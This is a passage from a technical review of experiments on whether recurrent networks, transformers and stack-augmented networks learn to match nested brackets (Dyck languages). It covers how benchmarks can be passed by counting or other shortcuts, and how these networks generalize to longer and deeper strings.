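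Counting can also pass some tests that use Dyck-2. In a 2018 experiment by Skachkova and colleagues, networks had to supply the missing last bracket of a valid string. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, point out that counters can do this perfectly. In `([]()`, the round counter is at 1 and the square counter at 0, so the missing bracket is `)`. Scrambling the five symbols would not change the answer, so a task like this can't show that a network has learned anything about nesting. Counting fails when a network must give the shortest completion of a prefix with two types still open, such as `([`, because counters do not record order.

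Accept-or-reject tests have a similar weakness, which is harder to spot. In FLaRe, half of the invalid strings are random sequences of symbols. The other half are valid strings with random edits, usually only a few, that each insert, delete or replace one symbol. Butoi and colleagues added the edited strings because random ones are too easy to reject. For example, counting the opening and closing brackets of each type is enough to reject more than 98 percent of random strings of length 40 with two bracket types.

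Keeping one counter per bracket type is enough to reject every string that is one edit away from a valid one. Inserting or deleting a bracket changes the final count for its type by one, and replacing a bracket with any other symbol leaves at least one counter away from zero. An invalid string that passes must therefore be at least two edits from any valid one. For example, exchanging the `]` and the last `)` of `([]())` gives `([)()]`, in which both counters stay at or above zero and finish at zero although the pairs cross. A test meant to rule out counting needs many invalid strings like this one, and random edits rarely produce them.

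FLaRe is still a hard test in other ways. The transformer that Butoi and colleagues examined did worst on strings one or two edits away from valid ones, which suggests that it was not counting accurately either.

*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) uses the same kinds of invalid string for most of its grammars, but not for Boolean formulas. For these, the transformer must accept true formulas and reject false ones. Both kinds are well formed, so checking the brackets doesn't help, and the network has to use the formula's structure to work out its value. This seems better than looking for ever subtler ways to damage a string.

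### Odd lengths

Every valid bracket string has an even length. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) made their invalid strings by deleting one bracket from a valid string, so every invalid string had an odd length. A model could get every answer right by checking whether the length is even, without distinguishing opening brackets from closing ones. Laber and colleagues noticed this problem but argue that the models did not exploit it, because the models' written answers often mention a stack.

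FLaRe has a weaker version of the same problem. About half of its random strings and many of its edited ones have odd lengths. If the three kinds of edit are equally likely, a rule that accepts every string of even length and rejects the rest would score between 74 and 79 percent on Dyck languages. That score is a more useful baseline than the 50 percent expected from guessing, especially since the transformers in one of FLaRe's two settings averaged 70 percent on Dyck-(2,3).

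### The last opening bracket

Another shortcut is to predict the partner of the last opening bracket read, even if that bracket is already closed. On `([]())` this rule gets all three closing brackets right, but it gets the last one right only because the most recent opening bracket, which is already closed, happens to have the right type. On `([])` the rule fails at the last position, where it predicts `]` instead of `)`.

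This rule's score depends on how the researchers sample strings. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language*, each step closes the current bracket with probability 0.5 if one is open, and otherwise opens a new one. In long strings, about half of the closing brackets therefore come directly after their partners. With two bracket types, the rule gets all of these right and about half of the others by chance, so it scores about 75 percent. With twenty types, it scores about 52 percent.

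A low depth limit makes the shortcut more effective. FLaRe's sampler for Dyck-(2,3) gives every legal move the same probability, so between depth zero and the limit, the next bracket is about twice as likely to be an opening one as a closing one. Long strings are therefore often near the limit, and a bracket that reaches the limit has to close immediately. By calculation, about three quarters of the closing brackets in long strings come directly after the brackets they match.

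The last-bracket rule fails when whole strings are scored. At 75 percent accuracy per closing bracket, it would get a string with 25 pairs entirely right less than once in a thousand strings. It also fails under the ten-position rule, because the last opening bracket before a distant closing bracket always belongs to a nested pair that has already closed. If bracket types are independent, the shortcut then does no better than chance, or 5 percent with twenty types.

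With only two bracket types, chance is 50 percent, and distance alone is a weaker safeguard. *Assessing the Unitary RNN as an End-to-End Compositional Model of Syntax* (2022) instead counts attractors, which are opening brackets of the wrong type inside a pair. The outer pair of `([][])` has two attractors, and the outer pair of `(()())` has none. A network that only copies the type of the last opening bracket gets every closing bracket in the second string right. If a network's accuracy stays high as the number of attractors grows, it is not simply using this shortcut.

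### Separating length from depth

Randomly generated strings tend to nest more deeply as they get longer. When opening and closing are equally likely, the average depth after n symbols is about √(2n/π), or 8 after 100 symbols and 16 after 400. Laber and colleagues open a bracket with probability 0.6 until the number of opening brackets reaches half the string's final length. The maximum depth is then about one sixth of the length, or 83 for a string of 500 symbols. If a network fails on long strings from either method, the cause may be length, depth or both.

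Bhattamishra and colleagues separated these possibilities with three kinds of data:

- strings of 2 to 50 symbols for training and 52 to 100 for testing, with no limit on depth
- the same ranges, plus test strings of up to 150 symbols, with depth never above 10
- strings of 2 to 100 symbols throughout, with deeper nesting in the test strings

The second set tests length at bounded depth, and the third tests depth within a fixed range of lengths.

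A test split that separates length from depth can still change a third property, such as how much text a single call involves. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses such a split for nested expressions that a model evaluates by calling itself. Accuracy was 76.4 percent on traces more than five times as long as the training limit. It rose to 85.0 percent when expressions containing a call with more text than any call in training were excluded, so part of the apparent failure on length came from these larger calls.

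More precise sampling can help with such problems. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) describes a way to fix how often a chosen symbol or finite-automaton transition occurs in a string. Earlier benchmarks fixed only the string's length. Since Dyck-(k,m) is finite-state, researchers could use this method to control how often strings reach a given depth.

The choice of which trained network to test also matters. Butoi and colleagues trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. To decide when to stop training, they used either a validation set with strings of up to 40 symbols or one with strings of up to 80. With the shorter set, nothing in the training process favours a network that handles longer strings, so success shows what the architecture tends to learn by itself. With the longer set, success shows only that training can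 find a solution when validation on longer strings helps select it.

### Splits that test for memorization

Friedman and colleagues created test sets that differ from the training data in more specific ways. They define a string's structure as its sequence of opening and closing brackets, ignoring bracket type, so `([])[]` and `[()]()` have the same structure. Their training set had 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10).

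The first test set combines structures seen in training with new bracket types. A network that passes cannot be relying on memorized training strings, but it could still remember where the matching opening bracket is in each structure and copy its type. Testing on unseen structures rules out this shortcut too.

Splitting test strings by whether their structure appeared in training can unintentionally split them by length too. Ten brackets of one type can nest in 42 ways and thirty in about 9.7 million, so a long test string is unlikely to share its structure with any training string. The longest familiar structure that Friedman and colleagues found had 30 symbols, so they divided the unseen structures into strings of up to 32 symbols and longer ones.

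Longer strings at depths seen in training rule out answers that depend on particular positions, but not a table with one entry for each possible stack, because a long string may contain no new stacks. New combinations of bracket types can test for such a table in Dyck-(20,10), which has far too many stacks to store. Dyck-(2,3) has so few stacks that ordinary training data will cover them all, so only deeper strings can detect the table there.

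For their depth test, Friedman and colleagues took strings from Dyck-(20,20) that reach a depth of at least 10. Success on new depths is strong evidence that a network isn't using a lookup table. Failure is hard to interpret, because the network may have a real stack with a fixed number of slots, or it may look brackets up by depth and not have learned to represent the new depths.

The table below shows which tests each strategy passes when it works exactly as described. "Table" means one stored entry for each stack that occurred in training, and "counters" means one counter for each bracket type. The last four rows cover only closing brackets at least ten positions from their matching opening brackets. For these, counters are reliable only when a single bracket type is open.

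| Test | Stack | Counters | Table | Last opening bracket | Lookup by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, legal next symbols | Yes | Yes | To trained depth | No | Yes |
| Shuffle-2, legal next symbols | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dyck-2, reject strings missing one bracket | Yes | Yes | To trained depth | No | Yes |
| Dyck-2, reject crossed pairs | Yes | No | To trained depth | No | Yes |
| Dyck-2, supply the last bracket | Yes | Yes | To trained depth | No | Yes |
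| Dyck-20, every closing bracket | Yes | Partly | Familiar stacks only | About half | Yes |
| Dyck-20, distant closing brackets | Yes | Rarely | Familiar stacks only | Chance | Yes |
| The same, with new stacks at trained depths | Yes | Rarely | No | Chance | Yes |
| The same, with longer strings at trained depths | Yes | Rarely | Familiar stacks only | Chance | If depth stays exact |
| The same, with new stacks at greater depths | If it has room | Rarely | No | Chance | If depth stays exact |

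## Results of testing networks on longer and deeper strings

The first researchers to test LSTMs on two or more bracket types mostly concluded that the networks had not learned a stack. Later researchers partly overturned this conclusion by tuning the networks more carefully, limiting the depth of the strings or training for longer. Strings nested more deeply than any in training have remained difficult for the networks.

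### Early verdicts against the LSTM

Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, generated a million strings of 100 symbols with two bracket types and trained LSTMs on half of them. The LSTMs read the start of a string and predicted the type of the next closing bracket. An LSTM with 50 hidden units was wrong on 0.38 percent of new cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, the number of hidden units needed to keep errors below 5 percent grew exponentially with the distance between a closing bracket and its partner, and with the depth of the nesting between them.

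Sennhauser and Berwick trained ten-unit LSTMs only on bracket pairs whose contents reached an odd depth. The error rate at even depths averaged 5.9 times the rate at odd depths. Leaving out every second distance between paired brackets raised the error rate 5.4 times. In larger networks, the ratio was between 8 and 14. They argued that a network that had learned the right rules would generalize, so the LSTMs must have learned a statistical approximation.

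If the error rate at familiar depths was close to 0.38 percent, fourteen times that is about 5 percent, which is far better than guessing. But the gap in error rates is hard to reconcile with a stack strategy, and a shortage of memory can't explain it, because a network with room for five open brackets also has room for four.

*Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?* (Bernardy, 2018) tested networks on deeper nesting than the training set contained. That set had about 100,000 strings of ten brackets, with five bracket types, so depth never exceeded five. For the test, Bernardy wrapped such strings in five more pairs. An LSTM with 40 units had an accuracy of only about 60 percent on closing brackets near the point where the outer five pairs began to close, rising to nearly 90 percent at the end of the string. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with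 no separate memory cell, did hardly better than guessing on the brackets furthest from their partners. Quadrupling the number of units made little difference to either network.

Oddly, the LSTM did best on the outermost brackets. According to Bernardy, this is because it counted to tell when the last bracket was due and separately remembered the first symbol. A stack packed into a single number would have failed on the outermost brackets first.

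In another of Bernardy's tests, the strings had up to 18 brackets but nested no deeper than the training strings. The LSTM's accuracy was at least 88 percent at every position. Depth was therefore a greater obstacle than length, at least for strings less than twice as long as the training strings.

Suzgun and colleagues compared Dyck-2 with languages that a network can handle by counting. They trained very small LSTMs on strings of 2 to 50 symbols and ran each experiment ten times. The table gives the median percentage of strings that the networks got entirely right.

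| Language | Hidden units | Training strings | New strings, 2–50 symbols | New strings, 52–100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 99.35 |
| Shuffle-6 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 98.14 |
| Dyck-2 | 4 | 35.82 | 31.29 | 0.20 |

Even the best run on Dyck-2 reached 48.24 percent accuracy on the shorter new strings and 1.46 percent on the longer ones. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can count, but that theirs had failed to learn a stack-based strategy.

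The scoring rule counts a string as correct only if every symbol is right, which makes the failure look more complete than it was. If errors are independent, a score of 48 percent on 30-symbol strings corresponds to about 97.6 percent accuracy per symbol, and a score of 1.46 percent on 70-symbol strings corresponds to about 94 percent.

More seriously, no run got more than 52.13 percent of the *training* strings right. Testing an LSTM that has not learned its training data can't show whether LSTMs generalize from it. The experiment is good evidence that these LSTMs learned to count much more easily than to match types, but it reveals little about what a well-trained LSTM would do with longer strings.

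### A verdict reversed by tuning

Bhattamishra and colleagues repeated the Dyck-2 experiment a year later and got a very different result. They generated 10,000 training strings from the same grammar, in the same range of lengths, and used the same scoring rule. But they tried about 56 combinations of settings for the recurrent networks and 144 for transformers, and averaged the scores of the best five. This table gives the percentage of strings entirely right after training on strings of 2 to 50 symbols:

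| Language and network | No depth cap, 2–50 | No depth cap, 52–100 | Depth at most 10, 2–50 | Depth at most 10, 52–100 | Depth at most 10, 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, LSTM | 99.5 | 75.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 95.1 | 21.8 | 99.9 | 92.1 | 36.3 |
| Dyck-3, LSTM | 97.3 | 54.0 | 99.7 | 96.3 | 89.5 |
| Dyck-3, transformer | 87.7 | 26.2 | 90.1 | 48.9 | 6.4 |
| Dyck-4, LSTM | 97.8 | 50.7 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 87.0 |
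| Dyck-4, transformer | 92.7 | 36.6 | 94.4 | 49.3 | 5.6 |

The results in the first column contradict those of Suzgun and colleagues, and Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that their own more extensive tuning explains the difference. They also found that LSTMs could learn Dyck-2 at these lengths within the earlier experiment's size limits, for example with eight hidden units, though the earlier Dyck-2 networks had only four.

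Four units may be too few. Hewitt and colleagues' slot memory uses 2m units for Dyck-(2,m), so four units hold only two open brackets and eight hold only four. Random strings of up to 50 symbols often nest more than four levels deep, so the eight-unit LSTMs probably packed more information into each unit than this construction does.

The successful experiment carries more weight than the failed one because it shows that training can reach a good solution, while the failure shows only that training did not reach one with the settings tried. Suzgun and colleagues used networks of the same size in all ten of their Dyck-2 runs, so we can infer little about LSTMs in general from their evidence that the LSTM lacks a stack strategy.

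However, the reversal does not establish that the tuned LSTMs had a stack. Bhattamishra and colleagues had one of them generate every string it classed as valid, up to ten symbols long, and it produced all 1,619 valid Dyck-2 strings and no others. But processing strings this short requires only 63 different stacks, few enough to store in a table. The scores on longer strings are better evidence of a stack because they show that the LSTM's procedure did not depend on particular positions.

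### Is the problem depth or the lack of a rule?

With depth capped at ten, the LSTM got 96.0 percent of Dyck-2 strings right at up to three times the training length. Without the cap, it got only 75.1 percent right at up to twice the training length. Most of the LSTM's errors on long random strings therefore seem to come from their deeper nesting.

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested depth separately, training both kinds of network on strings up to 15 levels deep and testing them on strings 16 to 20 levels deep. Accuracy fell gradually with each extra level for both.

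If the LSTM packs its stack into a few numbers, limited precision could cause this gradual decline even if the LSTM's rule for pushing and popping is correct. Bhattamishra and colleagues mention limited precision and an unstable encoding of the stack as possible causes, but say the exact mechanism is unclear.

An LSTM with one slot per open bracket would also fail at depth 16 if training had never used a sixteenth slot, because each slot has its own weights. A network without a stack rule could also do well at the trained depths and lose accuracy beyond them. Sennhauser and Berwick's missing depths are a sharper test because the network had already handled greater depths. The results of Bhattamishra and colleagues do not explain that gap.

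Transformers handled extra depth somewhat better than LSTMs but extra length much worse, even when depth was capped. If transformers look up brackets by depth, that would explain their advantage on deeper strings, because the type of each open bracket can stay at that bracket's position. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that transformers did worse on longer strings because those strings used position codes that did not occur in training.

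### Neural networks on the Chomsky hierarchy

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, asked whether the hierarchy predicts which networks generalize to longer inputs. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, using inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. Their score was the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over all test lengths, for the best of ten runs. They counted 90 percent as success.

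None of the tasks is a Dyck language, because each requires the network to turn one string into another. Four are context-free:

| Task | Simple RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply pushes and pops to a given stack | 56.0 | 59.1 | 57.5 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Evaluate bracketed arithmetic | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 |
| Solve an equation for an unknown | 51.0 | 67.8 | 25.7 |

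Guessing scores 50 percent on the first two tasks and 20 percent on the arithmetic. Every network in the table failed every task, although the scoring was generous. Networks with a built-in stack succeeded on the first three tasks. Solving an equation is harder because the network has to track several possible values of the unknown at once.

These results are weaker evidence against the LSTM than they first appear. A machine that reverses a string with a stack must push the entire string before it can pop anything, so the stack grows from at most 40 items in training to as many as 500 in the test. Given Bhattamishra and colleagues' results, we would expect even an LSTM that does well at bounded depth to fail here. Delétang and colleagues' experiment shows that ordinary networks did not learn procedures that work with stacks of any size, but it does not test the bounded nesting that Hewitt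 and colleagues had in mind.

The transformers also failed on some regular tasks. On parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s is even or odd, they scored 52.0 percent, while simple RNNs and LSTMs scored 100 percent. Delétang and colleagues tried five ways of encoding position and suspect that all of them cause trouble on long inputs. When they plotted first-layer activations for string reversal, the activations for inputs of 50 symbols looked much like those for inputs of 40, but those for inputs of 150 looked completely different.

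Delétang and colleagues treat success at these lengths as strong evidence that a network has learned the right algorithm. They are more cautious about interpreting failure, noting that their training might have missed weights that would work.

### Generalization that arrives late

Whether a network passes these tests can also depend on when training stops. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10) for 400,000 steps, with ten random starting points. They tested the networks on closing brackets far from their opening brackets, in strings whose pattern of opening and closing did not occur in training. Accuracy on ordinary held-out strings levelled off early, but accuracy on the new structures kept rising long afterwards. They call this structural grokking, after an earlier finding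 that small networks can begin to generalize long after they have fitted their training data.

Researchers usually stop training when accuracy on ordinary held-out data stops improving. Stopping then would have greatly underestimated what the transformers could learn here. Murty and colleagues found the same delayed improvement in two English tasks, turning statements into questions and changing the tense of verbs. On the question task, average accuracy on new structures was below 40 percent at the usual stopping point and rose to nearly 90 percent by the end of training. The training loss had already flattened after about 10,000 of the 300,000 steps, so it did not indicate that accuracy would later improve.

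Researchers who examined one of these transformers early in training and again later could reach opposite conclusions about whether it relied on familiar structures, and both conclusions might be right. Murty and colleagues describe the change as a gradual shift from memorization to generalization. This is plausible for Dyck, though the general rule the network learns could be lookup by depth rather than a stack.

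Friedman and colleagues found the same delay in smaller transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. By the end of training, these models were nearly perfect on new structures but scored about 75 percent on the deeper strings from Dyck-(20,20), where guessing would give 5 percent.

That figure probably overstates how well they handled new depths, because a string that reaches depth 15 also contains many pairs at depths seen in training. Training longer might help with deeper nesting, but late generalization to new structures does not show that it does.

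### Results from 2024 to 2026

By late 2026, researchers had tested many newer recurrent networks alongside LSTMs and transformers. Several could learn to match brackets at bounded depth, but few were still reliably accurate far beyond the lengths and depths seen in training.

State-space models are recurrent networks whose new state is a linear function of the old one, which makes them faster to train on long sequences. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) recreated Yao and colleagues' experiment with Mamba, a well-known state-space model. Mamba with two layers could model Dyck languages of bounded depth, as a theorem in the paper predicts.

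Newer recurrent networks do not always generalize better than older ones. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) reran three of Delétang and colleagues' regular tasks. On parity, simple RNNs and LSTMs scored 100 percent every time, while the newer Gated DeltaNet scored about 53 percent and the state-space model S5 about 50. Such networks could still succeed at bracket matching, because parity requires counting in cycles of two and Dyck languages of bounded depth require no such counting.

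*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* reports that a network trained on Dyck-(30,5) strings of at most 40 symbols kept about 80 percent accuracy up to length 100,000. The network has no external stack and updates its state five times for each symbol, using the same weights each time. LSTMs, transformers and Mamba2 lost accuracy soon after the test strings exceeded the training length.

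The strings in this test were long but regular, such as `[()()()()`. After each `(`, the correct closing bracket is `)`, which is easy to predict. After each `)`, it is `]`, which requires remembering the first symbol. A network that got only the easy half right would score 50 percent. The fast-slow network scored 80 percent overall, so if it got every easy answer right, it got about 60 percent of the hard ones. That is far above chance with thirty bracket types, but well below the 100 percent that a perfect stack would score.

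The other networks failed even though these strings need hardly any depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues' success at three times the training length evidently does not extend to every kind of long string. But the regular pattern was also new to the networks, so length may not have been the only cause. The paper argues that the difficulty lies in learning from short strings, since Yao and colleagues had already proved that a small transformer can represent the solution.

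For transformers, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* provides the most systematic recent evidence. It trained networks on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. Each task was tried with 135 networks, covering three network sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five random starting points, and it passed if any one of them succeeded. Dyck-1 without a depth cap passed, but Dyck-2 failed with or without a cap. Dyck-2 with capped depth is easy for transformers according to six theories of what they can compute. Transformers did learn it when training and test lengths matched, but what they learned did not work on longer strings.

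On Dyck-1, transformers generalized to longer strings when nesting depth was unlimited but not when it was capped, so depth alone cannot explain their failures. However, they had done worse without the cap in tests that used one fixed design and matched training and test lengths. Position encoding strongly affects such results, and the best encoding depends on the task.

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) trained a small transformer on short expressions with nesting of depth 0 or 1. The transformer failed at depth 2 and beyond. Training with deeper examples let it handle simple nesting up to depth 7, but it no longer generalized to longer inputs. A neural cellular automaton, in which many small units communicate only with their neighbours, showed the same trade-off. The paper therefore attributes the trade-off more to the training method, which used inputs of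 at most 12 symbols, than to the design of either network.

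## Networks with a built-in external memory

An LSTM that closes brackets correctly stores its record of the open ones somewhere in a vector of numbers that is hard to interpret. Some researchers give a network a separate memory, often a stack, with a few named operations, so they can see what the network pushes and pops. These networks are a useful comparison group because they show what a learned stack strategy looks like, and whether training finds one when the network already has a stack.

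### A stack that gradient descent can train

Training changes each weight in a network slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This can't teach a network to use an ordinary stack, because a push either happens or doesn't, and a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't affect whether it happens. A differentiable stack replaces this choice with a mixture. At each step, a neural network called the controller outputs a new item, a push weight and a pop weight, and the two weights add up to one. The new stack is the weighted average of the stack after a full push and the stack after a full pop.

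Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov proposed a stack of this kind in 2015, and Suzgun and colleagues used a simple version in their memory-augmented networks. If a is the push weight, b the pop weight, n the new item and s[0] the top of the stack, the update is:

`new s[0] = a × n + b × old s[1]`
`new s[i] = a × old s[i−1] + b × old s[i+1]`, for every lower position i

Suppose the stack holds 0.8 above 0.3, the new item is 0.5, and the weights are 0.9 for push and 0.1 for pop:

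| Position | Old stack | After a full push | After a full pop | New stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 |

If the next step is mostly a pop, with a pop weight of 0.9, a push weight of 0.1 and a new item of 0, this stack goes to about 0.65, 0.29, 0.07 and 0.03, whereas a real stack would go back to 0.8 and 0.3. The items blur a little more with each step unless the weights are very close to 0 and 1.

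### The neural network pushdown automaton

The continuous stack is older than the formula above. In *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (1993), Sun, Giles and colleagues gave each symbol on the stack a length between 0 and 1. The controller outputs one number between −1 and 1. A positive number pushes that length of the current input symbol, and a negative number removes that length from the top. The controller then reads the top of the stack to a depth of 1. If an `a` of length 0.4 lies above a `b` of length 0.7, the controller reads 0.4 of `a` and 0.6 of `b`. An action of −0.86 would then remove all of the `a` and a length of 0.46 from the `b`.

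Sun and colleagues gave the network feedback only at the end of each string, without specifying when it should push or pop. A valid string had to leave the stack empty and the controller in a designated state. For one bracket type, they trained the network on 50 strings of at most eight symbols. It then correctly classified all of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 symbols, but failed on longer ones because small errors accumulated.

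They then extracted a discrete automaton from the network by rounding each action to −1, 0 or 1 and each state neuron to one of five values, and tracing every transition the rounded network could make. The automaton pushes at each opening bracket, pops at each closing one, and uses two extra states to check for an empty stack at the end. On random strings of 50 to 100 symbols, it corrected all of the original network's mistakes.

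An extracted automaton is better evidence than a test score because we can work out what it does on every string. But this automaton is not evidence of a stack strategy. Sun and colleagues point out that its stack is "in fact only a counter", since no action depends on which symbol is on top.

Their palindrome experiment is therefore more informative. The strings consist of `a`s and `b`s, then a `c` to mark the middle, then the first half in reverse, as in `abcba`. The network has to remember the order of the symbols, but the marker shows it where the middle is. It learned this only when Sun and colleagues gave the controller a separate weight for every combination of state neurons and taught it to enter a "trap state" at the first mismatch.

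The trained network made four errors on the 29,523 strings of up to nine symbols. After rounding, it made none on the 21.5 million strings of up to fifteen. The extracted automaton has seven states when three would be enough, but it pops only when the input matches the top of the stack, which a counter cannot do. On some invalid strings, the automaton leaves the trap state if it keeps reading, so it is correct only if an external rule stops it there.

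One of the four errors suggests that the extracted automaton describes the original network, even though rounding changes the network. On `ababcbaba`, the original network pushed and popped in the right places, but its pops were incomplete. By the last symbol it was reading 0.65 of an `a` and 0.35 of a leftover `b`, and it popped only 0.28. The network seems to have followed the right procedure with accumulating error, rather than used a table with a missing entry.

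A network can avoid this drift in principle. In *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020) passed every value on the stack through a steep S-shaped function after each step to move the values back towards 0 or 1. They proved that if the function is steep enough, a network with hand-chosen weights stays within any chosen small distance of a true pushdown automaton for strings of any length.

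### Several bracket types

Suzgun and colleagues trained three kinds of network with external memory on Dyck-2, Dyck-3 and Dyck-6. The Stack-RNN and Stack-LSTM use the stack described above, with a simple RNN or an LSTM as the controller. The Baby-NTM has a fixed row of memory cells and five operations that shift or rotate the row. The task, scoring and string lengths were the same as in their earlier experiments on counting, with test strings of 52 to 100 symbols. The table gives the percentage of test strings correct over ten runs, as median and mean:

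| Network | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without a stack | 1.02 / 1.39 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0 / 0.01 |
| Stack-RNN | 100 / 99.99 | 100 / 80.00 | 99.99 / 99.85 |
| Stack-LSTM | 98.25 / 87.51 | 61.54 / 55.49 | 99.18 / 98.23 |
| Baby-NTM | 99.91 / 68.73 | 23.44 / 44.51 | 99.97 / 99.87 |

Dyck-6 looks easier than Dyck-3 in the table only because its networks were larger and trained on more strings. The Dyck-2 and Dyck-3 networks had 8 hidden units and stored one number in each memory position. With those settings, no network scored above 60.38 percent on Dyck-6. The Dyck-6 scores in the table come from networks with 12 hidden units, five numbers per position and three times as many training strings.

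The gap between the first row and the others overstates the benefit of a stack, since Bhattamishra and colleagues later got far better results from carefully tuned LSTMs. But the Stack-RNN differs from a simple RNN only in having a stack, and the simple RNN got no Dyck-2 test strings right, so the stack must help substantially.

To find out how trained networks worked, Suzgun and colleagues plotted their operation weights and memory contents as they read a string. One Baby-NTM trained on Dyck-2 used "rotate right" for `(`, "pop right" for `[` and "pop left" for both closing brackets. If the memory is [x, y, 0, 0], rotating right and popping right both give [0, x, y, 0], and the network then adds a new value to the first cell. Both operations therefore act as stack pushes as long as the last cell is empty. "Pop left" discards the first cell and shifts the rest left, which is a stack pop. The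 network also kept a distinctive value of about 0.45 in memory that marked when no brackets were open.

So even named operations need interpreting. A plot of one string shows only that the memory changed as a stack would on that string, and the network might behave differently on others. Suzgun and colleagues report that the plots for other networks were similar, though some had learned more complex representations.

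### A read head that counts

Deleu and Dureau (2016) used a more general memory in *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines*. A Neural Turing Machine has a bank of memory locations, here 128, and a controller that moves a read head and a write head among them. The heads are soft, so each spreads its attention over several locations. The network had to classify strings of one bracket type, with fewer than 12 symbols, as valid or invalid. Invalid strings had as many opening brackets as closing ones, so the network could not identify them by comparing the totals. The controller was not recurrent, so anything it needed to remember had to be in the memory or in the positions of the heads.

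The read head moved up one place at each opening bracket and down one at each closing bracket, while the write head wrote almost nothing. Deleu and Dureau conclude that the network was "actually emulating a stack with its read head".

"Counter" is a more accurate description, because the head's position is a single number that goes up and down by one, and the network stored almost nothing else. We can't tell from this experiment whether the network would have used its memory as a stack if the task had required one. With two bracket types, a stack strategy would require the network to write each bracket's type at the head's current position and read it again on the way down, which would be easy to see in the same plots.

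With this counter, the network separated valid from invalid strings perfectly at up to about 20 times the training length, then began to make errors on strings of around 240 symbols. Deleu and Dureau suggest that the head was running out of locations, but this seems unlikely because random balanced strings of 240 symbols nest only about 18 deep on average, far short of the 128 available. The soft head may instead have become less precise as it moved, much as the continuous stack blurs.

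### Searching for the shortest network

Another way to get a readable memory is to make the whole network small. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) looked for the network that minimizes |G| + |D:G|. |G| is the number of bits needed to describe the network, including its units, connections and weights, and |D:G| is the number of bits needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions. Minimizing the sum penalizes both networks that memorize strings, which have a large |G|, and networks that are too simple, which have a large |D:G|. Gradient descent can't add or remove units, so they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with the lowest totals.

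For Dyck-1, the search found a network that counts open brackets. One unit holds 1 − o, where o is the number of open brackets. The network is small enough that Lan and colleagues could prove that, at every depth, it never allows a closing bracket when none is open, or the end of the string while a bracket is open. The probability of another opening bracket should always be 0.3, but the network's estimate falls from 1/3 at depth 1 to 1/9 at depth 10.

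For Dyck-2, Lan and colleagues first built a network by hand to check that the search could in principle find a stack. Like Korsky and Berwick's network, it stores the open brackets in one number, here a base-3 integer with the digit 2 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. To push a bracket, the network multiplies the integer by 3 and adds the new digit. The remainder after dividing by 3 gives the top of the stack. To pop, the network drops the last digit. After `([` the integer is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, whose remainder is 1, so the next closing bracket must be `]`. Popping leaves 2, so the closing bracket after that must be `)`.

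The search did not find this network or one as good. Its best result had a description length of 148,497, against 147,804 for the hand-built stack. Lower is better, so the stack was the better solution under the search's own goal. Lan and colleagues suggest that half a stack may be no more useful than none, in which case a search that proceeds by small changes would find no intermediate improvements leading to a full stack.

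Even so, the network it found handled 99.27 percent of steps correctly, meaning that it gave very low probability to every illegal symbol and to no legal one. The training strings opened brackets with probability 0.3, so each further level of nesting was less than half as common as the one before. On such strings, a network can get almost every step right without a fully working stack.

### Networks that ignore their stack

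Having a stack does not guarantee using it. Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, compared two controllers, an LSTM and a single linear layer with no memory of its own. Their stack gives each item a strength between 0 and 1, much like the lengths in Sun and colleagues' design. The table shows the median accuracy over ten runs, with test strings roughly twice as long as the training strings for reversal and up to five times as long for brackets:

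| Task and controller | With stack, training | With stack, test | No stack, training | No stack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string, linear | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| Reverse a string, LSTM | 89.3 | 71.0 | 86.5 | 68.6 |
| Close two bracket types, linear | 97.0 | 80.3 | 71.8 | 60.5 |
| Close two bracket types, LSTM | 100.0 | 86.8 | 100.0 | 85.8 |

On the reversal task, the linear controller pushed every symbol and then popped them all, as intended. The LSTM controller pushed and popped at the same rate throughout the string and apparently relied on its hidden state.

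On brackets, the stack hardly changed the LSTM's accuracy but made a large difference to the linear controller's. The scores alone don't show that the linear controller learned to use a stack, because in the run that Hao and colleagues plotted, it never popped. It kept overwriting the top of the stack with new information, using the stack as unstructured memory. The training data made this easy, since about 44 percent of opening brackets were closed immediately. A network could score 71.9 percent by closing the bracket it had just read and otherwise always guessing `]`.

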